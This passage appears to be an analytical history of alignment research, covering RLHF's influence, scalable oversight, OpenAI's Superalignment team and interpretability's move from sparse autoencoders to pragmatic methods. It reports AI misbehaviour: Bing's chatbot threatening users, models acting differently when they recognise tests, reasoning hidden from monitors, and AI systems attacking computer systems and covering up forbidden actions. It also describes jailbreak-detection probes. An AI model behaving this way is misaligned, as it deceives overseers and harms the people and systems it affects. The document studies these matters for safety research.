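Other figures from InstructGPT fit the question better. About 73% of the time, raters preferred it to the model that had only imitated written answers. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, and these did slightly worse than the model that imitated written answers. Askell and colleagues found that models trained on rankings did much better than models trained by imitation when answers varied in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.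 But they also found that a prompt containing 14 invented conversations was enough to make a language model act like a helpful assistant. RLHF was clearly better than the alternatives, though by much less than a hundredfold difference in size suggests. Nobody has measured whether a chatbot that raters liked somewhat less would have failed or just been less successful.

Habryka and Ngo both point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, which sometimes called itself Sydney and insulted or threatened users. Ngo writes that Microsoft had not used RLHF on it, and Habryka thought the same, based on an outsider's guess. If they were right, a chatbot without RLHF was close to unusable. But one commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that two earlier models without RLHF did not. Another pointed out that it searched the web, so users could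 plant pages there to provoke it. Bing was unusual in several ways, so its behavior alone cannot show whether a chatbot needs RLHF to be usable.

The best evidence that companies would have built RLHF anyway would be teams that developed it with no connection to the alignment researchers. Christiano thought Schulman would have built it or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety. The early projects at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not independent of each other either, since Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI before taking it to DeepMind, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. However, Ouyang and colleagues list several earlier papers by other groups that used human feedback to train systems for translation, conversation and story writing. The basic idea was therefore available, and customers wanted models that followed instructions.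 It seems very likely that somebody would have used the idea to meet that demand, but much less clear when.

Asking about timing also avoids the question of how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, which may have no definite answer. Christiano eventually guessed that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses concern the whole release, not just RLHF, but the two men disagreed less than the argument over $10 billion suggests.

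Even a correct estimate of one team's effect can mislead when several teams reason the same way. Suppose three teams of safety-minded researchers would finish a chatbot in months 10, 12 and 14, and the first team without such concerns would finish in month 30. If the fastest team stops, the chatbot arrives two months later. If either of the others stops, nothing changes. Each team can truthfully say that it makes little difference, yet if all three stopped, the delay would be 20 months. Ngo makes this complaint about the argument that "someone else would do it". In 2022, that someone else was most likely another group of alignment researchers using the same argument.

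Some evidence suggests that teams with a working chatbot could choose whether to release it. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up a race. If that is right, OpenAI's decision brought the public release of such a chatbot forward by less than it would have if no rival had been close.

### Why the next step received less work

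The simplest internal explanation is that the models were too weak. OpenAI tried a version of the idea in 2021, when it trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages, which people could check, and then summarizing the summaries. One reader judged the results "merely okay". Christiano has said that he expected debate and methods that split up problems to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. For several years, postponing these methods was therefore reasonable by Laudan's standard, and probably by Lakatos's.

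Some critics thought that amplification and debate would fail with any model. Yudkowsky argued that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how copies of the model work together, and Ngo broadly agrees. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a collection of objections, quotes one critic's view that RLHF, amplification and debate all reward claims that people find convincing, whether or not they are true. If that is right, amplification and debate share the main weakness of RLHF, the method they were supposed to improve on. Supporters of debate reply that the second debater is there to make false claims less convincing, and experiments can test whether it does.

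Commercial incentives also favored RLHF. Raters could judge most of what customers wanted from a chatbot in 2022, so RLHF was good enough for a commercial product. Better oversight would matter mainly for tasks that the models could not yet do. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective argued that companies will solve problems that are easy to see and tend to neglect the others. This would explain why RLHF quickly attracted many people and its successors did not. But the weakness of the models explains it just as well, because until models could do work that raters could not judge, better oversight offered little to sell and little to study.

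Ngo thinks companies took an easier path than designing ways for people to verify the results. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced some of the human ratings with ratings by an AI system that followed written principles, and Ngo complains that the company went on handing more of the checking to AI. Christiano and Leike had always planned to use AI assistance, so this was not a complete change of direction. But in recursive reward modelling a person makes the final judgement with an assistant's help, whereas with AI ratings a person may never look at the answer.

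### The promise of computing power

RLHF leaves unsolved the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve it within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

The promise referred to computing power OpenAI had already secured, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the initial 20% would be 1.25% of the total after four years (20% ÷ 2⁴). If it quadrupled every year, as the power used to train leading models roughly did at the time, the share would be under 0.1%. The promised amount was still large for alignment research, provided the team received it.

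The team does not seem to have received its 20% of OpenAI's compute. In May 2024, ten months after OpenAI announced the team, Leike and Sutskever left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for compute.

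If OpenAI withheld the computing power to use it for products, this was an external influence on scalable oversight. It would be internal if OpenAI's leaders thought the research was poor and would have given more for better results, but neither Leike's statement nor Fortune's report suggests this. The team had published encouraging, though partial, results on weak-to-strong generalization in its first months, and ten months would be early to give up on a four-year project. The team's end is harder to explain, because Sutskever might well have left however much computing power it had. In November 2023 he had voted with OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days.

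Leike moved to Anthropic the same month to lead a group working on scalable oversight and related problems. OpenAI's decisions therefore affected where and how fast people did this research, but did not stop it.

### Whether the next step ever came

Ngo writes that, "to a first approximation", the next thing after RLHF never came. This is too strong as a description of the whole field, but it may be a fair description of OpenAI, where Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight and says that neither went very far.

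The evidence on debate has improved since language models became good enough to argue. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters knew the story and could quote it to the judge, so the experiment does not show that debate would work when the judge has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

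Theorists have worked on that harder case. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that an honest opponent knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is, roughly, that small errors in judging the parts of an argument do not add up to a large error about the whole, which may not be true of real arguments. Ngo accepts that debate has substantive theoretical results, but when he wrote the retrospective, he had not evaluated this line of work and had seen no sign of a major insight in it.

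In 2026 Anthropic still had a scalable oversight team, led by Marks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company uses the team's methods in training. Marks publishes less than before, partly because some of the work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models and partly because some of it makes the models more valuable.

Ngo also predicts that scalable oversight will soon be very important commercially, because companies want to train models on tasks whose results nobody can easily check. Ngo expects them to develop methods that are good enough for their current models, but not for much more capable ones. Work on oversight should grow quickly as these tasks become valuable, whether commercial incentives or the weakness of the models explains most of the earlier delay. If incentives explain it, companies should lose interest in methods that go beyond what their next product needs.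 If the weakness of the models explains it, researchers should also go on to the harder cases Christiano had in mind.

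## Why interpretability grew and then changed its aims

For years the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to explain neural networks completely. By December 2026 both had turned to more limited work that could be used for safety sooner. Both teams published their reasons, which a historian can compare with the circumstances that would have pushed them toward the same change.

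### How sparse autoencoders became popular

Researchers first tried to understand networks one neuron at a time. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata were studying InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, and many of its neurons seemed to make no sense. The best-known of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a 2023 project at OpenAI that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

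If superposition was the cause, researchers had to untangle the concepts before they could study them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual tool for sparse coding, is a second, simpler network that tries to do this. When a language model reads a word, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Call the list x. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites x as a weighted sum of them:

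x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training penalizes the SAE for reconstructing x inaccurately and for using many of the weights f at once. Each weight, called a "latent", is meant to represent one concept. In 2023, Anthropic and an outside group both reported promising results on small language models. Researchers had a good internal reason to adopt the technique because it addressed an obstacle that most of the field recognized.

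Interpretability was also easy to take up. Newcomers could work on models as small as GPT-2 Small, and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma models. Training programs such as MATS supplied supervisors, including Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Anthropic's team published quickly and informally, and its *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) included minor points that the team was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". Google DeepMind said those updates inspired its own, in which it named scaling up SAEs as one of its two main goals. Nearly every safety funder supported interpretability work, and investors backed Goodfire, an interpretability startup. Sales can only have been a small part of the attraction, since the study of company research incentives found only indirect commercial benefits.

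Low cost is partly an internal reason to choose a technique, but SAEs became popular before many people had checked whether they were useful. In early 2025, the post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* complained that SAEs had been the "hot topic" for a year and a half while few studies compared them rigorously with simpler methods. Most researchers measured how accurately an SAE reproduced the activations and how few latents it needed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the first half of 2024 as an effort to improve these "pretty mediocre metrics" and doubts he learned much from it.

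John Wentworth argued that visible progress determines which research survives, but he made an exception for interpretability. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) counts against that exception, because researchers could improve SAE metrics every few months without knowing whether they understood the model any better.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations using weights learned from labelled examples.

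The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompts because it had been trained on them directly. But a linear probe can also pick up accidental features of its training examples. A detector built from a few meaningful latents should ignore those features, so the team predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to drop its safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

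The prediction failed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single latent could not fit the training examples, and one using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

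SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a quirk in the data. One latent separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar quirks, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations that would have let them keep faith in the technique. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, or better training might produce an SAE that finds it. They said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had reported failures when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things, and the few successes seemed contrived. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool and said that others should still work on them. Lakatos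 would have allowed the team to continue its SAE research, but Laudan would have advised it to switch because simpler methods were solving problems faster.

The team had also changed its standard for judging SAEs. By the older measures SAEs were still improving, and they fell behind only when the team compared them with simple methods on a practical task. SAEs had also looked weak by a stricter version of the older standard, which matters because someone who wanted a complete explanation of a network could reject the practical test. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model forced to run on an SAE's reconstruction performs like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied at the time that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality, which the practical test later gave the team a way to do.

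### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team generalized this lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It recommended instead that researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

The team's favourite example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had often recognized that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's group took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, which didn't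 require a full account of the model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave two main reasons for the change. Progress toward fully explaining models had been disappointing, and newer models behaved in ways worth studying that older ones had not, such as acting differently in tests. Both are internal reasons. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly valued work that would help if general AI arrived in two to five. Short timelines are a borderline reason because they count as internal by the standard of expected impact but not by Lakatos's. The team said, though, that it would want quick feedback even if general AI were 20 years away.

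According to the post, the team was not trying to prove itself useful to Google. The reasons given are that the team has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies had made the same case earlier. The second reason is more useful because a historian can check it.

### Anthropic's change

Anthropic changed its aims later. In June 2026 it was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). That December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved from a long-term effort to explain networks fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

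Interpretability changed its aims partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activations into ordinary language was going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described one way to do this. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

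Lindsey's other reasons concerned recent models. People can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down, but Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it publicly.

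Some of this evidence came too late to have started the change. Lindsey wrote that priorities had shifted "over the past year", but Mythos 5.2 did not appear until November 2026. The later evidence could have strengthened the case for a change already under way.

The two companies also influenced each other. Lindsey and several colleagues commented on drafts of Google DeepMind's post, which thanked Lindsey among those who had made its points earlier. Lindsey's group had five people at the time, but a year later Lindsey announced similar priorities for the whole interpretability team. The approach may have spread within Anthropic because it had proved useful in pre-release audits, which would be partly a selection explanation.

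The table sets the stated reasons for each change beside a circumstance that would have favoured it anyway.

| Change | Stated reasons | Favourable circumstance | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind gives SAEs less priority, March 2025 | SAEs lost to linear probes and did badly in other groups' tests | Companies want cheap monitors, and probes are cheap | Whether researchers with no product to monitor also lost confidence in SAEs |
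| Google DeepMind turns pragmatic, December 2025 | Full explanation progressed slowly, and new models offered better problems | Many people expected powerful AI soon, and Google needs to fix its models' faults | Whether researchers who expect powerful AI much later also turned, and whether the team keeps up projects of no use to Google |
| Anthropic shortens its horizon, December 2026 | Full explanation proved difficult, and models' written reasoning became less revealing | Anthropic had incidents to explain and models to monitor in production | Whether the change began before the incidents, and whether the team would go back if a method of full explanation worked |

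Companies wanted cheap monitors. In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design for probes that could run on every query, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). A separate monitoring model about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running that model, whereas a probe costs almost nothing because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. Probes were also more accurate in Google DeepMind's test.

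### What groups outside the companies did

If groups with no product to sell turned away from SAEs on the same evidence, company needs become a less likely explanation. In the best-known outside study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on many datasets and found that the SAE probes had no consistent advantage. Simpler methods even matched SAEs at spotting flaws in a dataset, the one use that had impressed Google DeepMind. But the study was not very independent, because the lead authors did the work in Nanda's MATS group, with him as a co-author. Kantamneni later joined Anthropic and helped lead its work on natural-language descriptions.

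Such overlaps are common in this field. The long survey *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* has authors from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, several nonprofits, and universities including MIT and Harvard. Agreement among these institutions is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), who work at universities in Grenoble and a medical school in New York, point out that SAEs and other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random and which have therefore learned nothing. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis, found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions.

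*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE could therefore score well on the field's usual measure, the share of variation it accounts for, and still miss nearly all the features it was meant to find.

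Both studies came out after Google DeepMind had changed course, so they may have been responses to it. But they used new evidence of different kinds, and it supported the same conclusion. This makes the internal explanation for the loss of confidence in SAEs fairly strong.

The failures are a weaker explanation for the shorter horizon. Meloux and colleagues also asked for a "pragmatic" approach, but they meant that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and report their uncertainty. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from a group at Oxford, gives the limits of SAEs as one possible motive for working with natural language, and imagines a doctor questioning a diagnostic system. Neither group responded to the failures by looking for safety work that would produce results within 18 months.

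Some researchers outside the leading AI companies had favoured practical tests before the companies did. Google DeepMind named Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt as examples. This is evidence against a purely commercial explanation of the change, although all three work on AI safety, so their views on timelines may have influenced them too. But Steinhardt, who co-founded the research group Transluce, replied in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that the pragmatic and ambitious camps were each missing something.

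The field changed its aims gradually. Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability in 2025, fewer than on sparse coding.

### Researchers who still want a full explanation

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of trying to understand networks fully. Gao argued that a real understanding of a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is going on inside it, and that researchers were finding simpler circuits that more faithfully described what the network does. Critics reply that a model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could hold a complete explanation of the model in mind. Gao's position weakens the claim that researchers turned to pragmatic work because companies employ them, since OpenAI also has products to monitor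 and incidents to explain.

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected to its approach to choosing research. He thinks people who ask in advance how their work will be useful within ten years are less likely to make fundamental discoveries. The team accepted that this might be true and said its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do. The team still thought the field did too much undirected research, because many researchers enjoy that kind most.

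The most radical dissent came in October 2026 from Cammarata, now at Goodfire, who argued that the field had misread its own early evidence and that neurons were mostly understandable all along. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also argued that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then extended to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

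Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the cases his team examined in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, adds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Knowing what each neuron does is still some way from explaining how billions of them together produce a decision.

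If Cammarata is right, the failure of SAEs is weak evidence about whether full explanation is possible. Superposition and the need for an SAE to undo it would belong to the agenda's protective belt, so researchers could drop both, go back to studying neurons, and keep the hard core, which is the assumption that networks have understandable parts. Google DeepMind's decision would still have been reasonable on the evidence it had in 2025, but the company would have given up the larger aim partly because one tool had failed.

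Commercial interest can also favour long-term work. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If many researchers return to full explanation, it will matter whether groups without a stake in Goodfire have replicated its results first.

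## Whether histories of alignment are partisan

Most accounts of why alignment agendas rose or fell come from people who worked on one of them. These people know things that outsiders didn't see, but they also have careers, friends and past decisions to defend. Lakatos's distinction between internal and external history makes it easy for them to favour their own side, because they can explain its successes internally and its failures externally even when all their dates are correct.

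### A test for partisanship

A history is partisan if it sorts causes into rational and non-rational in a way that favours its author's agenda. Thoroughly partisan authors write that their side succeeded because it was right and that its rivals failed because they were wrong. When their side fails or a rival succeeds, they attribute the outcome to money, status, luck or muddled thinking.

A reader can turn this into a rough score. Let S be the share of a side's successes that the author explains by good reasons, and F the share of its failures that the author explains by good reasons for giving up on it:

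partisanship = ½ × [(S for own side − S for rivals) + (F for rivals − F for own side)]

A complete partisan scores 1, and an author who treats both sides alike scores 0. An author scores 0.5 if they give good reasons for 75% of their own side's successes and 25% of its failures, and for 25% of their rivals' successes and 75% of their rivals' failures.

A high score doesn't prove bias, since one side may have had the better arguments and the other more money. Opposite accounts of the same events by authors on different sides are also weak evidence of bias, because people tend to join the agenda they find most convincing. An honest researcher who thinks debate is promising will probably work on it and write that it grew on its merits.

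A double standard of evidence is a better sign of bias. An author who accepts the stated reasons of researchers on one side but looks for hidden motives on the other should have some evidence that hidden motives were more common there.

### Selection, distortion and description

Histories can favour one side in three ways, some easier to correct than others. The first is selection, as when Ngo left out the grants that most increased Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI. Selection can also happen without any intention to mislead. In *What just happened?*, Ngo traces the turn towards practical alignment work mainly through Christiano, because Christiano published his reasoning in detail. Dario Amodei wrote a long document in favour of scaling around 2018, but it was never published. Ngo thanks Christiano for leaving a record and warns that others influenced events in ways that are harder to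 trace. Even so, a historian who depends on public writing will tend to blame the people who were most open about their reasoning.

The second is distortion, which means getting the facts wrong. Ngo mistakenly remarked that the larger model in an InstructGPT comparison had been through supervised fine-tuning, which made RLHF look more important than it was. Mistakes of this kind are the easiest to correct, because anyone can look up the experiment.

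The third is theory-laden description, in which an event is described in words that already imply a judgment of it. Kuhn objected to Lakatos in 1980 that historical facts come to the historian already interpreted. In alignment, the most contested terms are "alignment research" and "capabilities research". Ngo describes InstructGPT and its successors as capabilities work presented as safety work. Sam Marks of Anthropic replied in the comments that the distinction doesn't really carve "reality at its joints", so anyone studying one will keep asking questions about the other. If Marks is right, there is no definite count of how many "alignment researchers" moved to "capabilities".

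People can agree on how much work has gone into alignment and still disagree about whether it produced any progress, because they hold different theories of the problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay that defends incremental work, uses AI models to estimate that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety. It compares this with 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe and more than 3 million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, and guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. But the essay also notes that for people who think alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough, most of those years were probably wasted.

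Influence is just as hard to describe neutrally. Ngo treats money and power as having corrupted the field's judgement, while *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a short reply from September 2026, treats them as tools that a politically naive field failed to use. Analogies can also assume an answer before there is evidence for it. Wentworth's drunk looks for his keys under a streetlight although he lost them in the park, and Yudkowsky compares himself to a man shouting that a steamship is sinking while a better-dressed passenger gives it a 10% chance of sinking by next week. Readers of these stories know where the keys are and that the ship is sinking, but nobody knows the equivalent facts about alignment.

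Katherina Kinzel argued in 2015 that historical cases can give philosophical claims some support, though less than philosophers often assume, even though the facts in those cases are theory-laden. In 2001 the philosopher Joseph Pitt described a related dilemma about how historians choose their cases. If you choose a case because it illustrates your thesis, you may have picked or shaped it to fit. If you start from the case, you can't generalize, because one case, or even three, is too few. For example, someone who wants to show that companies corrupt safety research will naturally choose RLHF, while someone who starts from RLHF learns little about agent foundations.

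Richard Burian replied that case studies don't have to support universal claims. Historians can study a connected series of cases that bear on the same problem and limit their conclusions to that area of science. This deals with the second half of the dilemma better than the first, because a partisan can still choose a series of convenient cases. A historian of alignment could reduce that risk by fixing a selection rule in advance, such as covering every agenda that had at least ten full-time researchers in some year.

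### Three earlier cases

Lakatos himself wrote a history in which the apparent loser won. In the 1950s Carnap and Popper disagreed about whether the support that evidence gives a theory is a kind of probability. Carnap thought it was, and many philosophers believed he had the better of the argument. But his system had an awkward consequence. In its simplest version, if you have seen n swans and all were white, the probability that the next is white is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that the next m are all white is

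(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 98 white swans, the next is 99% likely to be white, but the chance that the next million will all be white is about 1 in 10,000. For a law about an unlimited number of swans, the probability is zero however many white ones you have seen. Carnap therefore suggested judging a law by how likely it is to hold in the next case. He pointed out that an engineer needs the laws of mechanics to hold for one bridge, not for the whole universe.

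In his 1968 paper, Lakatos described this as a retreat. Carnap had set out to measure the support for scientific theories and ended up with a measure that gave them none, so on Lakatos's account, Carnap's programme was degenerating and Popper had been right. Lakatos taught in the department that Popper had built at the London School of Economics. The difficulty was real, and anyone can check the mathematics. But a supporter of Carnap could call the same change a refinement, and Jaakko Hintikka had by then devised systems in which a universal law could have a probability above zero. Lakatos's verdict depended on his own standard for judging changes of problem.

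Urbach's 1974 verdict against the environmental explanation of IQ differences shows how quickly such a judgement can go wrong. In 1987 James Flynn published data from 14 countries in which average scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a single generation, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Environmentalists had not predicted such large gains, so Lakatos's original rule gave them little credit, but the hereditarian programme no longer seemed to be ahead. Flynn was not neutral either, since he had written a book against Arthur Jensen, the best-known hereditarian, and was looking for evidence on the question. His figures remained credible because psychologists who disagreed with him could check them.

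The closest precedent comes from AI itself. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, proved that the simplest perceptrons could not compute certain functions. For years AI researchers said the proof showed that neural networks were a dead end. In 1996 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who had done his doctorate at Edinburgh, the home of Bloor's strong programme, published a study of what he called the "official history" of the controversy.

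Olazaran did not dispute the proofs, which applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. It was still unknown whether networks with more layers would do better, and Minsky and Papert had offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to them would be sterile. Olazaran argued that people came to read the proofs as a verdict on the whole approach because symbolic AI was establishing itself, with its own funding and leading figures, and this reading justified its position. Researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the 1980s.

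The two sides' versions fit the partisan pattern. Many neural network researchers said that the book had cut off a promising field. In 1988 Minsky and Papert answered that progress had already stopped for lack of good theory, but Papert admitted that some hostility lay behind the book, along with a worry that money was going to the wrong research. Rosenblatt had died in 1971 and could not give his version. Hooker has since offered a third explanation, based on hardware, in which neither side is to blame.

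### How six authors explain their own side and its rivals

The table applies the test to the retrospectives by Wentworth, Ngo, Yudkowsky and Christiano, and to two defences of practical work from 2026.

| Author | Position | Causes given for own side | Causes given for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, *The Field of AI Alignment* | Favours theoretical work | Skilled people, often physicists, see ways into the hard problems; selection works against such problems | Selection for easy results, flinching, weak recruits, theories that suit companies |
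| Ngo, *What just happened?* and an earlier retrospective | Works on agent foundations; formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI | It had real insights; a funder deferred to people with credentials | Money, prestige and motivated reasoning; Christiano's forecasts were right |
| Yudkowsky, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* | Co-founder of MIRI | It held "saner beliefs" but did not control the money | Badly reasoned forecasts, backed by funding and reputation |
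| Christiano, defence of RLHF (2023) | Started the RLHF work at OpenAI | Researchers need to try simple methods first | He argues against their view and offers no hidden motive |
| Marks, comments on *What just happened?* | Leads scalable oversight at Anthropic | Practical methods give results that others can check | Overconfidence about spotting real progress, and a weakness for intellectual fads |
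| *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* | Defends incremental work | Language models turned out easier to align than feared, and methods improved | "Wishful thinking" about a single breakthrough; perhaps a financial motive for calling alignment trivial |

All six explain their own side's views by the reasons for them, and five attribute their rivals' views to at least one cause unrelated to evidence. But all six chose to write about a dispute, and researchers who find both sides reasonable have less motive to publish a retrospective. The table is therefore better evidence about published histories than about alignment researchers in general.

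Wentworth's post comes closest to the full pattern because it assumes that other researchers went wrong and explains only how. Readers who reject that assumption have no reason to accept the explanation. Wentworth told those who wanted to defend their work to do so under other posts, and apologized to them for being "very unfair". One LessWrong reviewer called this kind of post "armchair psychologizing", and another read most of Wentworth's post as a lover of physics-style approaches complaining about other people's taste.

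Yudkowsky's post is hard to classify as partisan because it invites disagreement. He wrote that he wanted to know if his view was unfair, and linked to an earlier occasion when he had immediately conceded a point to Open Philanthropy. But he also said that some evidence would not change his mind, including dissent among the staff and the organization's public statement that advanced AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, which he treated as an example of the problem. He had a fair reason to ask who controlled the money, but his conditions ruled out much of the evidence that outsiders can see.

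One respondent applied Yudkowsky's kind of explanation to Yudkowsky's own community. The respondent guessed that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more because they thought its staff reasoned well than because it had money, and that many in Yudkowsky's community deferred to him for the same reason. The respondent thought both groups underestimate how much they do this.

A history can also be partisan in how it assigns credit and blame. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective compared some defences of faster AI progress to "accounting fraud", because they credit someone's work with its good effects but treat its bad effects as inevitable. If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, as Christiano argued, most of its benefits would soon have arrived without him too. His critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming him for the chatbot boom while assuming that companies would have produced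 better-behaved models anyway. In reply to Marks, Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but thought that most of them were due to luck rather than the field's work.

### Evidence against the authors' own interests

Every author in the table also says something that a pure partisan would leave out, and Ngo does so most often. Ngo admits voting down a post by Adam Shimi for fear of alienating OpenAI. The post questioned the alignment community's closeness to AI companies, and Ngo is now horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was". According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the retrospectives, Ngo also regrets pushing alignment researchers to adopt the ideas of mainstream machine learning.

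These confessions are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because Ngo has changed sides. Ngo now prefers theory, so criticizing their own past at OpenAI means criticizing the camp they left, as converts often do. Two other passages are better evidence. Ngo faults the rationalists, the community around LessWrong in which agent foundations grew up, for treating informal and abstract arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. Here Ngo attributes a failure of their present side to its reasoning. Ngo also retracted an accusation against a rival after seeing more evidence, but left it visible with a note. The retrospective had contrasted people who withheld dangerous ideas with Amodei, who supposedly would not hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve with size.

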